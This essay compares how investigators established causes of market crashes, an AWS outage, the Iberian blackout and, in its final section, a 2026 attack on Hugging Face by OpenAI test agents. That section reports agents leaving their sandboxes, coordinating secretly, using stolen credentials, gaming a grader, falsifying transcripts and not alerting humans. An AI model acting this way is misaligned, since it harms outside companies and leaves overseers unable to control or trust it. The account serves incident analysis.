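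On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and take over the database. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC, and Congress would fund the system (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, by SIFMA, the brokers' main trade group, had called for this. The industry would probably still bear most of the cost, because the law requires the SEC to recover its budget through fees on trading, but Congress would have to approve the amount.

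The proposal keeps the 50-millisecond and one-second clock tolerances, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). It would also require firms to check their clocks before the market opens and during the day, and to keep the results for at least three years. Investigators could then use a clock's measured error instead of assuming the largest error the rule allows, which might help them order events more than a modest cut in the tolerance would. The existing system remains in place during the public comment period, which ends on January 25, 2027.

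### The Treasury market on October 15, 2014

While the exchanges were still planning the CAT, a similar shock hit a market it would not cover. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on October 15, 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds, which falls when their price rises, dropped 16 basis points and then recovered. No news in those minutes explained the move, and the weak retail sales figures released an hour earlier were too small a surprise to account for it.

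The Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the SEC and the CFTC published a joint staff report the following July. Their staff had detailed records from the futures exchange and from the main electronic platforms where dealers and high-frequency firms trade the bonds themselves. They named no single cause, but they found that the order books had thinned before the sharpest move, that some dealers had widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or briefly stopped quoting, and that high-frequency firms had kept trading heavily.

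This differs from the 2010 report, which gave one order the leading role, though either account could easily have included the withdrawal of dealers. The accounts may differ because the markets failed in different ways. The staff in 2010 may also have found a main trigger partly because one order was so much larger than the rest. A large seller is easier to spot in a record of trades and orders than a gradual loss of willing buyers or sellers, which no single participant obviously caused.

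The joint report also led to better records. Regulators did not regularly receive data on trades between dealers and their customers, so in July 2017 FINRA began requiring its members to report their Treasury trades, and in September 2022 the Federal Reserve extended the requirement to large banks. These reports cover only completed trades, so they would not show the thinning of the order books, which was central to the 2014 findings. Investigators would still have to get order data from the platforms.

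### What no order record contains

The CAT brings share-trading records closer to the standard of the 2010 E-mini data, though even those data did not resolve the dispute over what caused the crash. Investigators could use it to establish which firms stopped buying a given share, which brokers sent small investors' orders to the exchanges, and often whether a suspected cause came too late to have mattered. In 2010 the SEC's staff relied on interviews for some of this information.

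Investigators would still need interviews to learn why a firm stopped trading. If a program cancels its orders at 2:45 and places no more, the Consolidated Audit Trail shows only the cancellations. The record is the same whether the program hit a loss limit, failed a data check or was shut off by an employee, though each cause calls for a different remedy.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) includes the consolidated public price feed, but it does not record which feeds a particular program was reading or when each message reached it. Even with the CAT, investigators therefore could not have determined whether the late trade reports of May 6, 2010 misled trading programs or only coincided with the panic. The CAT also lacks the code, settings and risk limits that investigators would need to test what a program would have done under different conditions.

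A firm that considered buying and decided against it leaves no trace at all, since there is no order to report.

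## Two infrastructure failures of 2025: an Amazon cloud outage and the Iberian blackout

The market audit trail leaves out the code and settings of trading programs. Amazon had the code and settings it needed when part of its cloud service failed in October 2025, because it owned every program involved, and it published an explanation within about a week. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 involved equipment with many owners. European investigators took almost eleven months to finish their report, and the owners still disagree about who was responsible.

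### How Amazon's automation emptied an address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, services in its Northern Virginia region were failing from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19 until 2:20 p.m. the next day. The failures began with DynamoDB, a database that customers and many of Amazon's other services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into numerical internet addresses. DynamoDB's addresses belong to load balancers, machines that spread incoming requests across many servers.

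The set of load balancers changes often, so Amazon automated the updates. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers to use. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run independently in separate groups of data centres, so updates continue if one copy fails. On October 19, two of the copies (A and B below) interfered with each other:

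1. Enactor A picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the one in force, and began updating a list of addresses. It then ran unusually slowly.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans.
3. Enactor B picked up one of the newest plans and quickly applied it everywhere.
4. B then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
5. At the same moment, A reached DynamoDB's main address record and wrote its old plan over B's new one. A had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
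6. B's clean-up deleted A's plan because it was so old. But DynamoDB was now using that plan, so all the addresses in the record disappeared.

Programs looking up DynamoDB now got no address. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition because the result depends on which of two operations finishes first.

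Amazon's description is detailed enough to work out what would probably have happened if one step had been different.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Enactor A runs at normal speed | A finishes before B applies the newer plan; no outage |
| A checks the plan's age again just before writing | A rejects its old plan; no outage |
| The clean-up never deletes a plan in use | DynamoDB keeps old addresses, which may work less well |
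| The Enactors can repair an empty record | A short outage |

Under the but-for test, this outage had several causes, because the failure needed every step, whereas the invented market with three sellers had no cause that passed the test. AWS calls the race condition the "root cause" and also says that this defect triggered the incident. In the usual terms, A's delay was the trigger and the defect was a condition. Amazon's emphasis on the defect is practical, because engineers can remove it but cannot prevent programs from occasionally running slowly. The company does not explain why A was so slow that night. It mentions only that one Enactor can delay another when both try to update the same address.

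### Quick to diagnose, slow to repair

Amazon's engineers traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records in 50 minutes. It helped that the record was still empty when they looked, and that a lookup either returns an address or doesn't. They also didn't need anyone's permission to inspect the record or the programs that had changed it.

Explaining how the record became empty was harder, but the evidence was good. The plans had generation numbers or something equivalent, since the Enactors could tell which of two plans was newer. Investigators could therefore tell which plans were older without comparing clocks. The empty record is also evidence that A applied the old plan before B deleted it, because the reverse order would probably have left some addresses in the record. Amazon could also test its explanation by running the Planner and two Enactors with an artificial delay, though its account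 doesn't mention such a test.

Engineers restored the DNS records at 2:25 a.m., after 2 hours and 37 minutes. The disruption continued for almost twelve more hours, mainly because other systems could not process the backlog.

One of these systems manages the physical servers on which Amazon's customers rent virtual machines. It holds a "lease" on each server and needs DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. During the outage the leases gradually expired, and Amazon can't start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew so many leases that its attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting parts of the system, which had renewed every lease by 5:28.

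The new virtual machines then had to wait for their network settings. Automatic health checks tested some of them before the settings arrived, got no response, and took working load balancers out of service. When a later check succeeded, the system put them back. This switching overloaded the health checks, which led to more removals, until engineers turned off automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.

Under the but-for test, the empty DNS record was a cause of both the outage and its length. The lease system's inability to catch up did not start the outage, but without it most of the disruption would probably have ended before 3 a.m.

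Amazon's account also covers only Amazon's part in the harm. The messaging service Signal stopped working for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. The failure affected Signal's users partly because Signal had chosen to depend on Amazon, a choice in which Amazon's engineers had no say.

After any major failure, AWS promises to publish a summary of its scope, the contributing factors and the planned fixes. The company writes these summaries itself, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has left out something embarrassing. Still, in this one Amazon admits to a serious design error. It also switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the defect, which it would be unlikely to do if it did not believe its own explanation.

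### How high voltage spread through the Spanish grid

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. Digital Substation puts the loss at 25,638 megawatts (MW) in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Restoring power took up to 16 hours. This was the first European blackout in which excessive voltage drove the collapse.

Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded transmission lines tend to raise it. In Spain, conventional power stations had to adjust how much reactive power they absorbed. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, could also connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which staff switched by hand. Most wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their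 output, as the rules required, so a plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, even if the voltage was already too high.

In the half hour before the blackout, power flows in the grid twice began to swing back and forth. The operators calmed the swings by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines. According to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the investigators' final report, these measures also raised the voltage, because each line now carried less power. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors minutes earlier, when the swings pushed the voltage down.

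The collapse then took about a minute and a half. The times below come from Power Magazine and the investigators' press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW; voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
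| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France fails |

Protective devices disconnect a plant when its voltage gets too high, to prevent damage to its equipment. But the plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, which kept the voltage down. Each disconnection raised the voltage at the remaining plants, whose protective devices then disconnected them too. Like Amazon's health checks, the devices removed equipment that the system needed.

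Two things made this more likely. Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts at times, compared with 420 elsewhere in Europe, but some generators only had to stay connected up to that voltage, so the grid could be within its permitted range and still be about to lose generators. Other plants had protective devices that disconnected them at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or did so instantly when they should have waited for a brief spike to pass.

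The automatic emergency plans made no difference. They disconnect customers when there is too little generation, which reduces the load on the lines. When voltage is already too high, reducing the load can raise it further, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). EPRI, an American research institute, did the review for two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa.

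### What the investigators could not find out

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel two weeks after the blackout, as EU law requires. The panel's factual report of October 3, 2025 covered what happened, and its final report of March 20, 2026 covered the causes.

The panel spent much of the first phase getting data. By May 28, it had asked the Spanish ministry for help in a letter from ENTSO-E (2025). Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, reported that the panel sent about 150 formal requests over five months, and that some companies refused to let others pass on their data. Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, said that some data, such as records from household solar panels, "simply doesn't exist". According to S&P Global, even Red Eléctrica's final figures came late, because its measuring equipment had lost power in the blackout.

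The Spanish government had similar trouble. It set up a committee within two days of the blackout, but the committee relied on companies to provide information voluntarily. When it asked 67 of them for permission to publish their data, one agreed, six refused, three wanted to approve the text first, and 57 gave no express permission. The published report therefore identifies individual plants only where the committee considered it essential, which makes the report hard for outsiders to check.

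The final report left some questions unanswered, as passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) show. The panel couldn't determine why some plants disconnected before the collapse. Protective devices can make high-speed recordings of voltage and current when they act, but the plants' owners said they had no such recordings. A further 208 MW of small wind and solar plants reduced output or disconnected for unknown reasons. The panel also couldn't establish the exact order of many events, because they happened so close together and not all the clocks were synchronized well enough.

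These gaps matter more for judging individual plants than for understanding the collapse. The rising voltage and the three large losses of generation are clear. But without a recording, nobody can tell whether a particular plant's device responded correctly to dangerous voltage or disconnected the plant too early.

### The operator and the power companies blame each other

The government's June 2025 report faulted Red Eléctrica for reducing its capacity to regulate voltage on the day of the blackout, and power stations for not controlling voltage as well as expected (Spain in English, 2025). Red Eléctrica replied the next day with its own report. Its operations director, Concha Sánchez, said that if the generators had met their obligations, "we would not have had a blackout".

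Aelec, the association of large power companies, answered that controlling voltage was the job of the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. In Aelec's study, the research institute Inesc Tec and the consultancy Compass Lexecon blamed Red Eléctrica for scheduling too few conventional power stations. The study used data from Aelec's members, according to Ara's *The power companies attribute the blackout to "poor management" by Red Eléctrica* (2025). By February 2026 the heads of Endesa and Iberdrola were telling the Senate that Red Eléctrica was solely responsible, according to Ara's *Endesa and Iberdrola again point the finger at Red Eléctrica* (2026).

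The two sides disagree about whether the voltage-controlling units that were running would have been enough if they had all performed properly. Red Eléctrica (2025) pointed out that more than 40 conventional units with a duty to control voltage were connected between noon and 1 p.m. EPRI noted that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled for that day was the lowest of 2025, and that nobody had replaced one that dropped out the night before. These figures can both be accurate, and neither resolves the disagreement.

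### Applying the but-for test to the blackout

The panel could test some explanations by changing one quantity in a simulation and recalculating what the grid would have done. This is more reliable than simulating the 2010 crash, because electricity follows known physical laws and protective devices follow fixed settings, while traders may change their minds.

Low inertia was not a but-for cause of the blackout, although some commentators blamed it. Inertia comes from heavy spinning generators and slows changes in the grid's frequency. The panel found that Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step with Europe with much more inertia, as the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes.

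The simulations also showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the collapse. Red Eléctrica treated this as proof that the power stations were at fault. Its statement on the final report (Red Eléctrica, 2026) described simulations, run by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout did not happen if certain conventional units absorbed more reactive power.

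This is good evidence that the missing absorption mattered, but it doesn't establish that the stations' breaches caused the blackout, because the rules may not have required the extra absorption. The rules told stations to match a reference value at least 75% of the time and did not specify how quickly they had to respond. A station could therefore comply for the month and still absorb too little in the minute that mattered. Testing Sánchez's claim would require deciding what compliance meant in that minute and then simulating it.

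The absorption could also have come from elsewhere.

| Possible source | What happened on April 28 | Who was responsible for it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional stations already running | Several met the reference value less than 75% of the time | Their owners |
| More conventional stations | The operator scheduled the fewest of any day in 2025 | Red Eléctrica |
| Shunt reactors | About 42% of capacity was disconnected at 12:32 | Red Eléctrica |
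| Wind and solar plants | Their absorption fell with their output | Whoever set the rules they followed |

If any one of these could have supplied enough, each failure to do so was a but-for cause. Choosing among them requires a norm, as it did with the absent buyers in 2010. If the norm is legal duty, the wind and solar plants are mostly excluded because they followed the rules, and attention shifts to the rules themselves. According to UKERC, Red Eléctrica had already identified this weakness in the rules and was waiting for regulatory approval to change them.

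This is compatible with Power Magazine's summary that no factor alone would have caused the collapse, because a factor can be necessary for a blackout without being enough to cause one by itself.

The test works less well on individual disconnections. The loss of the Granada transformer raised the voltage, and the next large loss came 19 seconds later, so the Granada loss may have been decisive. But the voltage was already rising and might have set off another device instead. In the last seconds, plants in several provinces disconnected almost simultaneously, and keeping any one of them connected would probably have changed nothing.

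Red Eléctrica also argues that operators have to plan for any single failure, while this blackout involved at least nine incorrect disconnections. But rising voltage was a common cause of all nine, and the narrow margin between permitted voltage and the level that triggers disconnection made it likely that several plants would disconnect together. This weakens the defence, which would be strong if the disconnections had been unrelated.

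### What single ownership changed

Amazon's investigators could read every relevant log without asking another company. The blackout panel spent months collecting data from the companies involved, but the number of owners explains only part of the delay. Companies in Portugal and France also owned separate parts of the grid, yet Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel got their data on time. No generators in Portugal had disconnected before 12:33:18, so companies there had less reason to worry about what their records might reveal. The risk of liability may therefore have caused some of the delay in Spain, although Spain also had far more data to collect.

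If nobody had recorded why a plant disconnected, a single company owning the whole grid would not have known either. Amazon could find the cause more easily partly because its automation left clear traces and its fault involved few programs. The Spanish grid had thousands of small plants that nobody monitored, so comparing the two failures can't show how much having a single owner helped by itself.

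Reproducible code helped Amazon explain how A and B had interfered with each other. On the grid, the closest equivalent is a protective device's settings and a recording of the voltage it measured, which together let an engineer calculate whether the device should have acted. The panel recommended a permanent framework for sharing such data, and drills to make sure companies can deliver it within 24 hours of a major failure.

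Ownership of the systems involved probably mattered most for accountability. Amazon's outage also had several but-for causes, all within Amazon, so outsiders did not need to decide whether the Enactor team or the lease team was more to blame. In Spain, each cause on the panel's list points to a different company or public body.

### After the final report

The panel reconstructed the events, then analysed their causes, and left liability to national authorities. Its briefing states that there was "not a single root cause" and shows how the factors led to one another, but not how much each contributed. This was reasonable, but it let readers emphasise whichever factors they liked. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) read the report as blaming nobody, while pv magazine wrote that it divided responsibility among the operator, the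 generators and the regulations.

Red Eléctrica announced on the day of publication that it "did not fail", noting that the panel had not listed its scheduling among the causes. Three months later, Aelec's president again blamed the operator for running so few conventional power stations, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). The companies could object to the panel's membership. Experts from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout had not affected, led the panel, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists one member from Red Eléctrica, three from the Spanish regulator and none from a power company.

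Aelec also argued that the operator had plenty of warning. It told Spain's lower house of parliament that disconnections of plants and customers had multiplied by 4.5 between 2021 and 2023, and that high voltage had disconnected equipment six days before the blackout. This makes some kind of voltage failure look foreseeable, though perhaps not the loss of the whole grid. But the argument is awkward for Aelec's members, the power companies, because they owned many of the plants and would have noticed the disconnections too.

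Few people now dispute that high voltage drove the collapse, and the panel's simulations ruled out low inertia as the explanation. The panel did not settle whether the grid operator or the power stations should have provided the missing absorption of reactive power.

That has passed to Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, which opened its first cases in April 2026 against Red Eléctrica and several power companies. The regulator is not neutral either, because the panel listed the rules it oversees among the causes. By December it was preparing its first fines, for minor breaches with a maximum of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) lists three cases as very serious, one against Red Eléctrica's parent company, one against Iberdrola and one against the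 operator of the Almaraz and Trillo nuclear plants.

According to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026), the regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's until last. Even those decisions may not establish who caused the blackout. Some of the cases concern conduct on other days, and when CNMC (2026) announced them, it said that alleging these breaches did not in itself attribute the blackout to the companies involved.

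## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan, act through software tools, observe the result and repeat. OpenAI ran every agent involved, much as Amazon owned every program in its 2025 outage. It also had transcripts of each agent's run, which recorded the agent's actions and written reasoning. After the flash crash, investigators had to interview firms to learn why they stopped trading, but investigators of this attack could read what the agents had written before they acted. However, the transcripts contained far too much text for people to read, parts were missing, and the agents had falsified other parts.

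### From a hacking test to a real attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a program with a known vulnerability and had to exploit it to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that on July 8, agents stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service that supplied software packages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 95% of the attacking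 agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says that within four hours the agents had a method for producing the right flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and thought an automatic grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this grader, and some thought Hugging Face might hold information about it.

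On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own code on the company's servers. In its technical report, OpenAI said that the attack affected 41 data-processing workers and that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

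Many of these agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

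### Two companies with different halves of the record

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI. The disclosure described an attack by autonomous agents, but the company did not know which model they used. Its staff used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The staff first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours. They learned what the attacking agents had done to Hugging Face's systems, but not who was running those agents. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement.

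OpenAI had the transcripts but did not know to look at them. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to other activity by the agents, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and that the name of one of OpenAI's servers had appeared in its investigation. These matches, which could only be made with records from both companies, are strong evidence that the two were looking at the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21.

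The two companies' accounts differ on how much access the agents gained. Hugging Face initially reported that they had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI later reported that they had gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and stolen credentials for its code, cloud and messaging systems. The accounts don't necessarily conflict, because Hugging Face was still assessing the damage when it published.

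OpenAI and METR differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls agents' attempts to look up solutions a primary driver of the attack. METR found that the agents were more interested in how the grader worked. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 60% mainly wanted information about the grader, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model assigned these labels, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully. The two motives also overlap, because an agent might want another agent's record to see how the grader had treated it. Hugging Face could learn from its logs only which files the agents took. The evidence about the grader comes from the transcripts and the messages on the board, both of which OpenAI held.

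### Three investigators and six days

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did the outside investigation. OpenAI planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, they took random messages from the board's archive and tried to trace them to the agents that had written them. They succeeded for only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

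OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. They concluded that they had transcripts for nearly all the relevant agents and just over 90% of those agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts still had small gaps.

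This is a good test because it checks one record against another. It can't detect agents that communicated only in other places, but the investigators' searches suggested that little communication happened there.

The transcripts recorded when each run started and ended, but not when each action happened. The investigators estimated the times of actions from moments when an agent saw a clock. When they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from the others, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to follow the attack hour by hour, but not always to determine which agent did something first.

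### Records that the agents had altered

On the third visit, the investigators found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries about what an agent had done. The agents had developed ways to falsify these records because they thought the grader would read them. An earlier search for deception had missed the false entries.

All the false entries that METR found were small, obvious tests. The investigators looked for subtler ones and found none, but successful tampering might be undetectable. They also could not rule out changes to the message archive, because OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. They thought significant changes were unlikely because they had seen agents try and fail to delete messages.

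OpenAI described the tampering differently, saying that none of the attempts it had observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may have meant that no agent edited a log afterwards (METR found no such edits either), or that its graders and monitors use a different record. But even an unedited log misleads an investigator if the result it recorded was false.

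The altered records don't cast much doubt on the main story, because the message board, Hugging Face's logs and the other transcripts support it. They matter more for claims about a single agent. If an agent's transcript shows it doing something harmless at a crucial moment, an investigator would want to confirm that with another source or a record the agent could not have altered.

### Relying on a model that had taken part

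Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

Some of the analysis was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent label, without making clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent to review the case, it suggested that the third agent had overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

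GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the attackers, so it was analyzing the behavior of copies of itself. METR found no sign that it had lied but was not confident it could tell. The investigators thought its summaries might make the agents seem better intentioned, or more impressive, than they were. This matters less for message counts, which anyone with the archive can check, than for a finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, which depends on the model's judgment of what counts as deception. Having another developer's model repeat a sample of the work would help, although Hugging Face's experience suggests that many commercial models would refuse.

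### What OpenAI kept out

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the research model was trained. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

They took no payment, but they acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some decisions in drafting the report and negotiating its redactions. They stood by their conclusions, though the admission suggests that the report's facts are more reliable than its tone.

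The agreed scope was probably a bigger limitation than the redactions. The investigators could answer seven questions, about the models, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behavior, whether the safeguards were adequate, or how well OpenAI had responded. The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from the last week. The only detailed evidence about several possible causes is therefore OpenAI's own.

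### Which causes pass the but-for test

OpenAI attributed the agents' behavior to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The two companies' accounts and the outside investigation suggest eight possible causes.

| Possible cause | Would the attack have happened without it? | What could test this |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the tests on July 7 | No | Already clear from the dates |
| The shared package service | Almost certainly not in this form | Mostly clear from the logs |
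| Impossible tasks | Probably not | A rerun with only solvable tasks |
| The false belief about grading | Probably not | A rerun with agents told how grading works |
| Long budgets | Unclear | A rerun with shorter budgets |
| Coordinating agents | Probably, without any single one; unclear without all of them | A rerun without their messages |
| No monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Depends on how staff would have responded | The monitors available in July, plus a study of past responses to alerts |
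| Training | Unclear | Retraining without the rewarded misbehavior |

The restart and the shared package service are the easiest causes to judge. The attacking agents began running after OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests, so without the restart there would have been no attack that week. The agents communicated mainly through the package service, which was also their main route to the internet. OpenAI had repaired and rebuilt the service after an earlier break-in but had kept the agents connected to it. After the attack, OpenAI removed it from these test environments. A restart without the service might have been safe, so the decision that mattered was to restart with the service still in place.

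OpenAI had several warnings before that decision. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been. On June 27, responders to a security alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and found the agents' message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the package service. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the message board's importance at the time.

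These warnings made another escape from the sandbox foreseeable, but it is less clear that they made an attack by hundreds of agents on another company foreseeable. OpenAI says in its blog post that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report, published the same day, it says they "could have". The difference may matter in court, since California has sued OpenAI over the attack.

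**Impossible tasks.** Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one they had solved. Some of this difference may be because agents with hard tasks kept working for longer and had more time to find the board. But the transcripts also support a causal link, because the agent that started the main board posted its first request for help after concluding that its task was impossible.

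Agents falsely believed that OpenAI's version of the grader checked how they had found the flag. Had they known that it did not, they could have submitted their flags on the first day and stopped. The belief was therefore probably a but-for cause of the attack, at least for the agents that mainly wanted to fool the grader. But correcting it would only have led them to cheat on the test undetected instead of attacking another company. If the grader had made this check, the belief would have been true, and the agents would presumably have behaved the same way.

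Some agents had budgets that let them work for days, with far more reasoning than OpenAI's public products allow. OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to use the message board. Shorter budgets might only have slowed the attack, though, because agents passed their work on. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget. As long as OpenAI kept launching agents, they could continue earlier agents' work.

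**Coordinating agents.** That newcomer sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, but it was not one of the main leaders of the Hugging Face attack. The main leaders assigned other agents to different parts of the work. No single agent seems to have been necessary, as in the example of Suzy and Billy's rocks, except that here there were hundreds of other agents. Another message board had already existed for about five hours when the main one began, so agents would probably have gathered there if the main one had not existed. Other agents also reproduced the main break-in methods within hours.

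It is harder to say what would have happened with no coordinators at all. The attack faded after all eleven of its main coordinators stopped on July 12, but many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, and their absence could explain the decline equally well. Only a quarter of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour gave an assignment from another agent as a reason for joining.

The attack is closer to overdetermination than to diffuse causation, because it had far more willing attackers than it needed. Diffuse causation is usually described as many reasonable actions adding up to harm, but many of these agents wrote that what they were doing was out of bounds.

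OpenAI had AI monitors that read agents' reasoning for misbehavior, but it did not run them on these tests. According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it used by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The transcripts are good evidence for this kind of claim, because a monitor that only reads does not change what the agents do before the alert. But OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behavior, so the July monitors might have done worse. The alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and when staff received an alert on June 27, they found the message board and let the run continue.

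OpenAI found that during one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and their unauthorized communication became more serious. Training sometimes rewarded this behavior, so it is a plausible cause, but the rise during training does not show how the model would have behaved without those rewards. GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the attack, so a model could take part without the research model's particular training. GPT-5.6 Sol agents made up a small share of the attackers, but this does not show that they were less willing to take part, because the published figures do not include how many agents of each model OpenAI launched.

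### Why nobody reran the attack

OpenAI was in a much better position to attempt a counterfactual replay than anyone studying the flash crash, because it owned the models and the test. But after the attack, it deactivated and encrypted the research model. The outside investigators could not use the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it ruled out the most direct way to test several of these causes.

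In a related experiment, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model compromises computer systems while attempting ExploitGym tasks. Adding the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products could cut this rate by a factor of more than 100.

This is good evidence that the missing safeguards mattered, but a hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the attack. Applied crudely to 700 attackers, it would leave seven, which could have been enough because very few agents made the discoveries that started the break-in. But seven agents might never have found one another. The outcome depends on how agents influence each other, so a replay would have to run many of them together. It would also have to be repeated, because a model can respond differently each time.

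### The case for independent investigations

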